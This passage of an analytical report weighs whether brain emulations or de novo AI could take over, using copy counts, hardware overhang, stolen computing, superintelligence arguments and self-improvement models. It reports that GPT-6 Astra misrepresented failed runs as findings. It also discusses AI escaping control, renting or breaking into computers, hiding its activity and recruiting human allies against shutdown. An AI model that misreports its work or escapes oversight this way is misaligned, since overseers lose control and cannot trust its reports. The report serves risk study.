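One reader objected that a developer who had spent 99% of the budget on training could not afford to run many copies. Karnofsky answered that a developer who had raised that money for a speculative project could surely raise as much again once it had worked, and that computing would keep getting cheaper. His answer is convincing, given how readily investors have paid for AI. Another reader noted that a system that had to keep learning while it worked might keep needing nearly its training budget. There would then be far fewer copies, because a large population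 depends on each copy being cheap to run.

The size of the training run is a bigger problem for applying the calculation to the present. At 4 × 10²² operations a second, all the AI chips forecast for the end of 2026, running at full capacity, would need about 290 days to perform 10³⁰ operations. Karnofsky assumes that one developer has that much computing to itself. The number of copies is proportional to the computing used in training, so if training took a thousandth as much, the developer could run about 300,000 copies for a year. A very large company has about that many workers, and governments have long experience of controlling such companies.

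Karnofsky also considered the objection that people could switch the computers off. He accepted that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expected businesses to be using AIs throughout the economy by then. He thought a large population of AIs could find human allies to own computers for it, or could hide its activity on computers it already used. He also thought warning signs would help less than people hope, because revolts often begin suddenly, once the rebels see that they could win together. A reader replied that the defenders would unite too, since almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover, whereas civil wars divide a population. Karnofsky and the reader both assume that the AIs act together. If they don't, their numbers matter much less.

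The same argument doesn't work for emulations on today's hardware, which has enough processing power for 400 million of Karnofsky's workers but enough memory for at most a few thousand emulated humans.

### Hardware overhang and stolen computing time

Whether a large population appears gradually or all at once depends on the hardware overhang. If the world's computers have a total capacity H when the software arrives, and each mind needs h, the first day's population could be as large as H/h. That population is larger if the software arrives late, because H has had more time to grow, or if efficiency suddenly improves, because h falls.

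For this reason, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner. While computers were slow, the first emulations would be few and would run slowly, and society could adapt as hardware improved. Eckersley and Sandberg also thought, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because a backlog of scans would allow more emulations to exist at the start. Those emulations would presumably also come from a greater variety of people, so copies of any one person would face competition from others.

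De novo AI has a larger overhang than emulation does, because companies have already bought millions of chips to run current models, and the same chips can run a better model as soon as it is finished. Caution about using AI could add to the overhang. Karnofsky pointed out that if people limited human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers, the rest would be available to the first system that escaped control and found a way to rent or break into them.

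Eckersley and Sandberg argued that much of the danger depends on computer security. If owners can in practice stop others from using their computers, a population of emulations can grow only as fast as it can pay for computing time. If computing time is easy to steal, the population can grow as fast as it can break into computers, and emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states. Publishing emulation software makes emulation safer if the computers that run it are secure, but may make it more dangerous if they are not. Eckersley and Sandberg leaned towards thinking that security was achievable, so they tentatively favoured open research.

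Stolen computing power would help an AI far more than an emulation. One emulation would fill the memory of about 250,000 home computers with 16 gigabytes each. Messages between homes take tens of milliseconds, hundreds of times longer than a step of the simulation, so an emulation run this way would probably think hundreds of times more slowly than a person. An AI model that needs 8 to 16 chips fits on one or two servers in a data centre, and a thief who got into those servers would have a complete working copy.

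Karnofsky was less hopeful about security than Eckersley and Sandberg because he thought weaknesses were common and not hard for competent people to find. A system might find enough badly defended machines to run a few hundred copies of itself. A million copies would need 8 to 16 million chips, between a fifth and two fifths of the world's stock. Most of those chips are in large data centres, whose owners would notice that their own work had stopped.

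### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The clearest current example of many copies working on one task comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about ninety years nobody knew whether the speeds in a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group of AI agents that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first ones started.

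The person-year formula gives 10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. This figure is rough because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through. The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

The run was cheap compared with emulation. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents used on all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, though the unreleased model that did the work may have cost more or less to run. At Astra's price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent-hour. That $6.5 million would rent the chips for one emulated mathematician for a week.

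Mathematics suits a large number of copies unusually well. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet and run programs, and they needed no deliveries, permits or laboratory results, so their waiting fraction was close to zero. They could also find out whether they had succeeded, because another 17 hours of work produced a version of the proof that a computer could check. Few steps in a takeover would involve so little waiting and have such a clear test of success.

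People also did some of the coordinating. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The mathematicians had some groups try to prove that flows always stay smooth and others try to prove the opposite. When nearly 100 agents settled a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the mathematicians moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, which counters the tendency of copies to think alike. Later, they used another AI tool to gather each group's best ideas and pass them on.

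A hundred agent-years is not much thinking for a problem this old. Two mathematicians working on it at any one time since 1934 would have put in more than 180 person-years. Each agent wrote about 40 tokens a second on average, perhaps 30 words, which is about twelve times as fast as people talk. If that counts as a twelvefold speedup, the run amounts to 1,200 person-years, or thirteen mathematicians working for ninety years. More than thirteen people have surely worked on these equations over that time, though the agents started from everything those people had published. Even so, the amount of thinking probably does not explain the result by itself, and how well the agents thought and how quickly they shared what they found must also have contributed.

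## Thinking better than any human

The other half of the first premise concerns how well a system thinks. With good enough hardware, emulated humans could run fast and in great numbers, but each would still have a human intellect. If de novo AI could do intellectual work that no number of fast humans could do, it would have an advantage that emulations could never gain from more computers.

### When numbers can't make up for ability

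Quality superintelligence means doing intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, though they could with unlimited time. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, observes that speed only saves time, since a slow machine can do whatever a machine ten times as fast can do, given ten times as long. By the same reasoning, people could run a language model by hand. To produce each word fragment, a network that uses a trillion adjustable numbers performs about two trillion arithmetic operations. A person doing one operation a second would need about 60,000 years to produce one fragment. A million people working at 10,000 times human speed would need a little over three minutes if they could divide the work perfectly, and none of them would have to understand the result.

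Those people would be carrying out someone else's program, so their success shouldn't count. A usable definition also needs limits on the number of people and how long they think. One could say that a mind has a quality advantage at a task if it usually succeeds, while N humans who each think for T subjective years would almost certainly fail, for any N and T achievable in practice. The humans may use any method they know or can work out, but they have to do the task themselves. Building a cleverer machine to do it for them would be what Bostrom calls indirect reach.

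Chess is a hard case for this definition. Suppose a million emulated amateurs, running at 10,000 times human speed, play one game against a much stronger opponent. They may confer, but they may not use a chess program. Chess federations express strength as an Elo rating, which predicts a player's average score per game (one point for a win, half for a draw):

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

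where *d* is the number of rating points by which the player is weaker. A deficit of 800 points gives an expected score of about 1%. At 2,000 points, which is roughly the gap between the best and worst human players according to Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, it is one in 100,000.

If the amateurs had that deficit and played a million separate games, they would score about ten points between them, so a few would probably win or draw. More generally, if each of N people has an independent chance *p* of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them does so is

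1 − (1 − p)^N

With a million people, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% if *p* is one in a million, but only one in a million if *p* is one in a trillion. Having more people can therefore make up for lower ability only if *p* is not far below 1/*N*.

But the amateurs have only one game and must agree on each move. Voting helps if their mistakes differ, but not if most of them overlook the same sacrifice. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, won an online game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from several strong young players.

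Dividing the calculation among the amateurs helps more. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the number of positions by 35. Together they can examine ten billion times as many positions as one ordinary amateur, enough to look six turns further, or more if they skip obviously bad lines.

The result then depends on whether an amateur can recognise a good move after somebody has found it. Amateurs can recognise checkmate, but they can't easily tell that a quiet position will turn out slightly better forty moves later. They could test such positions by playing them out against one another, and a two-hour clock would give each of them more than two subjective years for this. They would probably beat a master, partly because many of them would have improved beyond amateur level by then. They would probably lose to the best chess programs, which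 the strongest grandmasters can't beat.

Grace applies similar reasoning to mathematics. If several people can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve one of difficulty ten, then society can't either, and an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician would surpass all of humanity. This is right if the harder problem can't be broken into easier pieces. When work can be divided, a single better mind makes much less difference. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, still took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the century's most brilliant mathematicians, worked on it.

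### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control. *Superintelligence 8*, from Grace's 2014 reading group, lists them with their uses. The right-hand column of this table adds what would hold back a large population of fast emulated humans.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Main difficulty for fast emulated humans |
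|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own mind | They may not understand how their own brains work |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against opposition | A good plan is hard to recognise in advance |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control | The people they talk to think at ordinary speed |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure | Few, since they can quickly see whether an attack worked |
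| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport | Experiments take calendar time |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover | They cost a great deal to run |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that is better than every individual hacker does not have a hacking superpower if the world's security engineers can together keep it out.

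Outthinking people also gets harder as they get better tools. In Grace's example, an AI that makes pictures on its own initiative would be much faster than an artist in 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. A future AI would likewise be competing against people using whatever AI they still control.

One superpower might lead to others, since a system that excelled at AI research could build itself social skills. But a narrow superpower might also be easy to take away. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* worried about a trading program good enough to acquire much of the world's wealth. That wealth would consist of claims that other people could stop honouring, and another reader thought governments would close the stock markets, or make buyers sign on paper at the trading floor, rather than let one trader dominate them.

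### Intelligence and accumulated culture

Bostrom argues that humans dominate other animals because a small expansion in their mental faculties made them better at passing on culture. If such a small gain brought so much power, he reasons, a much larger one should bring extreme power.

Davis objects that much larger increases in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as a human does to a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if it compares more as an elephant does to a mouse. An elephant's brain is thousands of times larger than a mouse's, but elephants do not rule mice. Grace makes the same point about elephants and gnats.

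Davis also accuses Bostrom of treating intelligence as a single, potentially infinite quantity that makes its owner almost omnipotent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, replied in its 2015 *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom never says intelligence can be infinite or produce omnipotence. The correction is fair, but it doesn't address the example of elephants.

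A better reply is that elephants lack whatever lets humans build on one another's discoveries. Power seems to have jumped when our ancestors crossed some threshold, and a further gain in intelligence might cross another. Davis therefore gives good reason to doubt that power grows in proportion to intelligence, but his examples can't rule out another such threshold above us.

Grace's objection about culture starts from the same history. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the discoveries people made between Alice's time and his, and from banks, the internet and other systems that let large numbers of people coordinate. Human-level intelligence achieves almost nothing without these. Even with them, someone twice as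 clever as everybody else doesn't get technology twice as good, only a larger share of what anyone can buy.

Much of the best reply comes from Grace herself, who guesses that AI systems will easily beat humans at coordinating and at extracting what they need from humanity's stock of knowledge. A language model gets a large part of that stock from its training text, so it starts nearer to Bob than to Alice. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* went further, arguing that if better transmission of culture made humans powerful, then minds with more bandwidth and better storage and retrieval might become very powerful, even without greater individual intelligence. Another reader noted that humans, unlike chimpanzees, had already spread across the planet in the Stone Age, so the mental difference between them must have mattered a lot before much technology existed.

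These replies do not fully answer Grace's objection. People learn some things by living among others, and a factory's owner benefits from knowledge that nobody has written down. Bob's power also depends on his job, his legal rights and whether anyone listens to him. An AI that had read every book in the world could still lack all of these.

The cleverest people don't run the world either. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She doubts that humans are too alike in ability for the effect of intelligence to show, because machines took some forty years to cross the range of human skill at chess, from amateur standard in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997. But salaries are weak evidence about takeovers, because most clever people aren't trying to gain control of anything, and those who are have equally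 clever opponents.

### How much room there is above human skill

Grace's second objection is that some tasks leave little room for improvement, or "headroom". No machine can win at noughts and crosses against a person who plays correctly. She estimates that forks are already about 95% as good as they could be, so a brilliant designer could improve them only slightly.

Very complex tasks can also leave little room to outperform humans. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors in predicting the future. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would then extend the forecast by only about twenty days, the time the error takes to double ten times. If wars and elections are anything like this, no amount of intelligence would let an AI write a reliable plan for taking over the world a year in advance.

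The best reply is that a takeover is a contest, and Grace lists contests among the tasks with plenty of headroom because a player only has to beat the opponent. One of her readers argued that an AI slightly better than people at business could drive most of them out of business, and that slightly better tactics could defeat an army. An AI also doesn't need to predict a year ahead if it can react to each surprise sooner than its opponents.

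Grace answers that both sides can improve. She imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with about as many convictions as before. So limited headroom is a serious obstacle to a plan that needs near-perfect foresight or enormously better products, but a much smaller one in a direct conflict where only one side has a superhuman mind.

### Whether an AI must first become a civilization

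Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, argue that an AI wouldn't have to grow into a civilization before it became dangerous, even if human power comes from civilization. They make this argument in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say the hard part is getting a computer to solve a problem at all, and that speed and volume soon follow. Calculators are one of their examples. Speech recognition, video processing and real-time 3D graphics once needed the most powerful computers, but only for a few years.

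A new human takes decades to raise and educate, whereas developers can copy a trained AI at once onto every suitable computer they have. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025. They conclude that once AIs are clever enough for a million instances to take over, a million will soon be running. An AI could use human computers and industry until it had built its own.

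The precedents are good evidence that a working skill becomes cheap and plentiful, but weaker evidence about general power, because in each case people wanted more of one fixed skill. A million calculators do a million times as many sums as one, but an accounting firm also needs clients, a licence and staff who notice when the figures make no sense. Copying an AI likewise multiplies the abilities it already has, without adding missing abilities or the property and legal standing that Bob has and Alice lacks.

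Even "a few years" is a long time for a takeover that has to happen before anyone responds. The inference also depends on how many chips each additional instance needs. It fits de novo AI, which needs only a handful per instance, better than emulated humans, each of which would need tens of thousands.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect one AI to be far more capable than any human, so they put little weight on the comparison between instances and people. Their position rests mainly on the quality of the AI's thinking.

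### The uneven record of late 2026

AI has recently solved problems that had defeated human experts. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version in November, and that OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written version. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Fable 5.2 scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

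In these cases, AI succeeded where the specialists who tried had failed. That doesn't prove a quality advantage in the strict sense, because more people might have found the same proofs in another fifty years. Software can also check proofs, so a system can make many attempts and keep the one that works.

AI models have done less well at everyday professional work. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results as it would grade its employees' work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier criteria.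 Epoch would have rejected or returned every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, again, none met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart noted in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that month that Fable 5.2 had just set a record on the index. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and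 they preferred their own work to better work by people.

Epoch's tasks come from one organisation and have little to do with seizing power, so a model could fail them all and still be very good at hacking. The gap may also close soon. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than its predecessor had a month earlier, and Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try.

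In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, found a similar pattern. He calls Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI", meaning that it is as good as most experts at many kinds of computer work but falls well short in places. The model turned a small keyboard into a games console without published instructions. When asked to start a business, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments and planned a service that would have impressed Mollick as a term's work by a team of MBA students. But when he asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model could fix each fault in minutes but didn't detect any of them until he complained.

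In both sets of tests, the models often failed to recognise their own poor work. The chess amateurs have the same difficulty with quiet positions. Extra copies help a great deal when a check can pick out the best attempt, but much less when the copies all misjudge it in the same way.

A long plan can fail at its weakest step. Suppose a takeover needs ten steps that must all succeed. A system with a 90% chance of success at each step has a 35% chance overall (0.9¹⁰). A system with a 99% chance at nine steps and a 30% chance at the tenth has a 27% chance overall, and perfecting its nine strong skills would raise that only to 30%. It would gain more by finding a plan that avoids the tenth step, or a person willing to supply the judgement it lacks, as Mollick did in a few lines of feedback.

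### Where each kind of mind starts

An emulation begins with the strengths and weaknesses of the brain it copies. An emulated Epoch employee would meet Epoch's standard on the first day, but would be no more likely than the original to prove anything about Yang–Mills theory at a first attempt. Grace points out that people can hold only a few digits in their heads, and that they use mental machinery meant for one purpose for another. For example, she uses her intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics, and an emulation of her would do the same, but faster.

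Making an emulation think better than any human would require altering the copied brain. But if its builders did not understand how the brain produces intelligence, they would not know what to change. Researchers could try alterations on copies and keep the ones that helped, though they would be experimenting on people.

A de novo AI's strengths and weaknesses come from its training. Developers can automatically check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, and reward the model accordingly, but they can't check this way whether a website is dull or a chart is cluttered. This probably explains much of the unevenness in the AI's abilities, though not all of it. Strengths also differ between developers' models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics index and 164 on its software engineering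 index, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

De novo AI need not share the human mix of strengths and weaknesses, so some of its abilities can exceed the human limit while others remain below it. A government facing hostile emulations would know roughly what each one could do, because its own staff have the same kind of mind. The government would have to test a de novo AI to learn its abilities, and a poor result in one field would be little evidence of weakness in another.

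## Improving one's own software

So far, this report has assumed that both kinds of mind keep the software they started with. A system that could do research on its own software might widen its lead by running more minds on the same chips or by making each mind think better. Either change would give it more or better researchers for the next round of improvements. Whether this feedback leads to an intelligence explosion or fades depends mainly on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

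### An emulation project that employs its own product

Carl Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, described how the feedback might work for emulated minds. He imagined a billion-dollar project with thousands of engineers of varying skill. They produce a working emulation, then cut its running costs below the wages it could earn. The project's cheapest new engineer is then a copy of one it already has. The copy already knows the design, and it can run at high speed to catch up on fields it doesn't know. Progress then depends on how much hardware the project has, because experts are no longer scarce.

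Shulman used three quantities. The stock of knowledge *s* is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving the emulation. The hardware *h* is the amount of computing the project has, and the efficiency *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project therefore has *h* × *e* researchers at work, and knowledge accumulates at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

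He did not say how *e* depends on *s*, and one reader asked for somebody to explain the passage using equations. A simple choice is

e(s) = c × s^a

where *c* is a constant and *a* measures the returns to research. Doubling the accumulated research multiplies efficiency by 2^a, so efficiency doubles if *a* is 1 and rises by only 41% if *a* is 0.5. Knowledge then grows each year by the proportion

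(ds/dt)/s = h × c × s^(a−1)

If *a* is below 1, this percentage falls as *s* grows. If *a* equals 1, it stays the same and growth is exponential. If *a* is above 1, it keeps rising. Starting from a stock s₀, the full solutions are

- a < 1: s(t) = [s₀^(1−a) + (1−a)hct]^(1/(1−a))
- a = 1: s(t) = s₀ × exp(hct)
- a > 1: s(t) = [s₀^(1−a) − (a−1)hct]^(−1/(a−1)), which becomes infinite at t = s₀^(1−a)/((a−1)hc)

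Suppose the project has accumulated 20,000 researcher-years and has enough hardware to run 10,000 emulated researchers. The table shows how long it needs for each of three successive doublings of its efficiency.

| Returns to research | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| a = 1 | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| a = 1.5 | 10 months | 8 months | 6 months |

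In the last row, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and an infinite number of them would fit into four years. No program can improve that much on fixed hardware, so the formula must fail at some point. The earlier estimates of computing power give a rough idea of where. Copying the brain's mechanism takes about 300 to 1,000 times as many operations as doing the same mental work by whatever method works, so if the number of operations were the only limit, researchers could double the efficiency eight to ten times before closing the gap. A program that efficient would probably not be an emulation any more, because it would have stopped copying the brain's mechanism.

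### What ten times the hardware would do

Shulman claimed that whether there is an explosion depends on the amount of hardware. He wrote that self-improvement slows drastically with too little hardware, and that with ten times the amount needed for steady doubling there is "an immediate explosion of improvement in software".

His own equation does not support this. If we measure time in units of hardware-years, τ = h × t, the equation becomes

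ds/dτ = e(s)

and *h* has disappeared. A project with ten times the hardware goes through exactly the same stages in a tenth of the time. With *a* at 0.5, its first three doublings take about 5, 10 and 19 months instead of 4, 8 and 16 years, but each still takes twice as long as the one before. With *a* at 1.5, the explosion comes after five months instead of four years, but it would have come anyway. So the returns to research determine whether growth speeds up or slows down, and hardware determines only how fast the whole process runs.

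The claim makes more sense if people are still doing some of the work. Let *L* be the number of human researchers, so that

ds/dt = L + h × e(s)

If a project has 5,000 human engineers and hardware for only 50 emulated ones, doubling the efficiency of emulation adds 1% to its research staff. With hardware for 500,000 emulations, the same improvement nearly doubles the staff. Shulman makes a similar point in his own summary, that on a small hardware base each software improvement adds little to total research power. When the feedback begins to matter therefore depends on the amount of hardware, though what happens afterwards still depends on the returns to research.

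Growth can also be quick without being explosive. Shulman supposed that a government might give the project its server farms, which could then run many millions of copies. In the pessimistic case, where *a* is 0.5, a project with ten million emulated researchers instead of 10,000 would complete its first five doublings, a 32-fold gain in efficiency, in 45 days instead of 124 years. The next five would take about four years. The project would soon slow down, but it might have gained all it needed by then.

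Forty-five days is too optimistic, because a thousand times as many researchers do not make a thousand times as much progress. They duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a standard correction from growth economics, which raises the research effort to a power λ below 1:

ds/dt = (h × e(s))^λ

With λ at 0.5, a thousand times the hardware speeds things up only about 32 times. Growth becomes explosive only if *a* × λ exceeds 1, so *a* must be above 2.

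### Selling labour or doing research

Hanson, whom Shulman quotes at length, expected projects to start selling emulated labour once it was much cheaper than human labour, because the revenue "would likely be irresistible". Using emulations for research would then have an opportunity cost, the profit the project could have made by selling their labour. Suppose running an emulated engineer costs $30 an hour and a customer would pay $100. An hour of that engineer's research costs the project $100, the $30 plus $70 of lost profit, which is as much as hiring a person. This undermines Shulman's argument that cheap emulations suddenly make research cheap.

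Shulman's post contains some replies. Hanson himself expected that regulators and customers might take months or years to accept emulated workers, and using hours that nobody will buy forgoes no revenue. A government would not need the revenue, and Shulman thought that any government that learned of a cheap method would take over the project. The emulated engineers would also be worth more to the project than to a customer, since they already know the project's software. One can add that if millions of emulated engineers came onto the market, their wages would fall, and so would the opportunity cost of using them.

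The objection is good, but renting out emulations only slows progress. A project that rents out 90% of its emulations has a tenth of its hardware left for research, so it takes ten times as long to go through the same stages. It can recover some of that time by spending the revenue on more hardware.

A more serious problem is that emulations cost far too much. At the earlier estimate of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour for an emulated person, the price would have to fall by a factor of 200 to 800 to match an engineer who costs $100 an hour. No government could run millions of copies either, because all the hardware in the world would hold only about 2,000. Shulman's model starts only after engineers have made those savings in the ordinary way.

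### Altering a copied brain

Most of the gains in Shulman's model come from running the same mind on less computing power, which doesn't make it any cleverer. Hanson thought emulation teams would at first easily reduce the computing power needed by several orders of magnitude, by simplifying the simulation and checking that the emulation "stayed sane", but that further reductions would soon become hard to find.

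Making an emulated mind cleverer would take trial and error on altered copies. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", programmers' term for software so tangled that changing one part disturbs the rest. But she pointed out that evolution had improved brains by trying variations. An emulation project could alter copies or educate them differently, then copy whichever did best onto all its hardware. It could also save an emulation's state at peak productivity and restore it whenever the emulation got tired.

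Selection of this kind has steeply diminishing returns. Suppose that random alterations change ability by amounts that follow a bell curve, and that the average alteration lowers ability by two standard deviations. The best of 1,000 altered copies would then be about 1.2 standard deviations better than the original, and the best of a million about 2.9 better, so making a thousand times as many copies would only a little more than double the gain. All but a few of the copies would be less able than the original, and many would be badly damaged people.

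The trials also take time, because the only reliable way to tell whether an emulation has become a better researcher is to have it do research. If each trial lasts a subjective year and emulations run at five times human speed, one round takes about ten weeks of calendar time. A round with 1,000 copies would occupy half the world's AI chips.

The altered copies may also want different things from the original. Salamon warned that once people start editing them, brains "can become inhuman fast". Selecting copies only for ability does nothing to preserve the original's kindness, loyalty or whatever aim she started with. She could check each generation's values before starting the next, but this would slow the process down, and an emulation willing to discard thousands of damaged copies of herself might not take such care.

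Emulations might therefore do better to build de novo AI than to modify their own brains. Salamon thought this likely, since simulated researchers running faster than human ones could design such an AI sooner. This would use what Bostrom calls indirect reach, and the new AI would then have the advantage.

### Redesigning a trained network

De novo AI is easier to change than an emulated mind because engineers designed the training process and can run it again. They can alter the network's layout, data or tasks, train a small version, and test whether the change helped. They don't need to understand how the resulting network works or preserve the previous one's personality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes two benefits of better AI technology. Greater efficiency yields more AI research work from the same amount of computing, like Shulman's *e*. Greater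 capability reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do.

An emulated researcher can do everything her original could at a computer, so from the first day no task is left that only humans can do. Unless somebody alters her, she can improve only in efficiency. A de novo AI starts out unable to do some tasks, and the work is held up while people still have to do them. By Amdahl's law, AI can speed up a project at most fivefold if people still do a fifth of it. Once AI could do those last tasks too, the work would suddenly speed up. Emulations would see no such jump, because they can do all the tasks from the start.

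A second difference is who runs the research. Developers usually train a new AI model as a new network on many thousands of chips, so a system that escaped onto a few rented servers could run copies of itself but could hardly train a successor. To improve itself substantially, it would have to use its developer's computers, either with permission or undetected. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a shortage of training chips among the factors that could weaken the feedback loop, along with shortages of human labour, computing for experiments, and computing to run the AI researchers.

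### When experiments run short of computers

The shortage of computing for experiments is the most disputed of these. A thousand brilliant researchers with a single computer will spend most of their time waiting for it. If *C* is the computing available for experiments and *L* the thinking available, each measured relative to today, economists might write research output as

R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

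The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace the other. The equal weights of one half are illustrative. The table shows how much faster research goes when thinking increases and the computers stay the same.

| σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | no faster | no faster | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | none |
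| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | none |

If σ is below 1, then, no amount of extra thinking can produce an intelligence explosion without more computers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for leading AI companies from their spending on research computing and wages. Their two models gave opposite results. In the first, computing and labour were strong substitutes, which would allow an explosion. The second accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing as models grow, and its estimate of σ was close to zero. They acknowledged that they had little data, so their work is better evidence about what σ depends on than about its value. A shortage of chips needn't stop researchers if they can test an idea on a small model and trust the result, but it probably will if they need a full-size test.

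Critics of the intelligence explosion make the same point more generally. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, among those who expect fundamental constraints or diminishing returns to prevent self-improvement from rapidly taking AI beyond human control. In Shulman's terms, they think *a* is too low, or will fall as the easy improvements run out.

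### The pace of research at Anthropic

Until 2026 this argument had little direct evidence. From August to October that year, the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models (including unreleased ones), computing, staffing and the use of AI. According to Lorica's summary of the results, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing does not explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

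The main measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests this may be because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

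Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative so that other developers wouldn't see it. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

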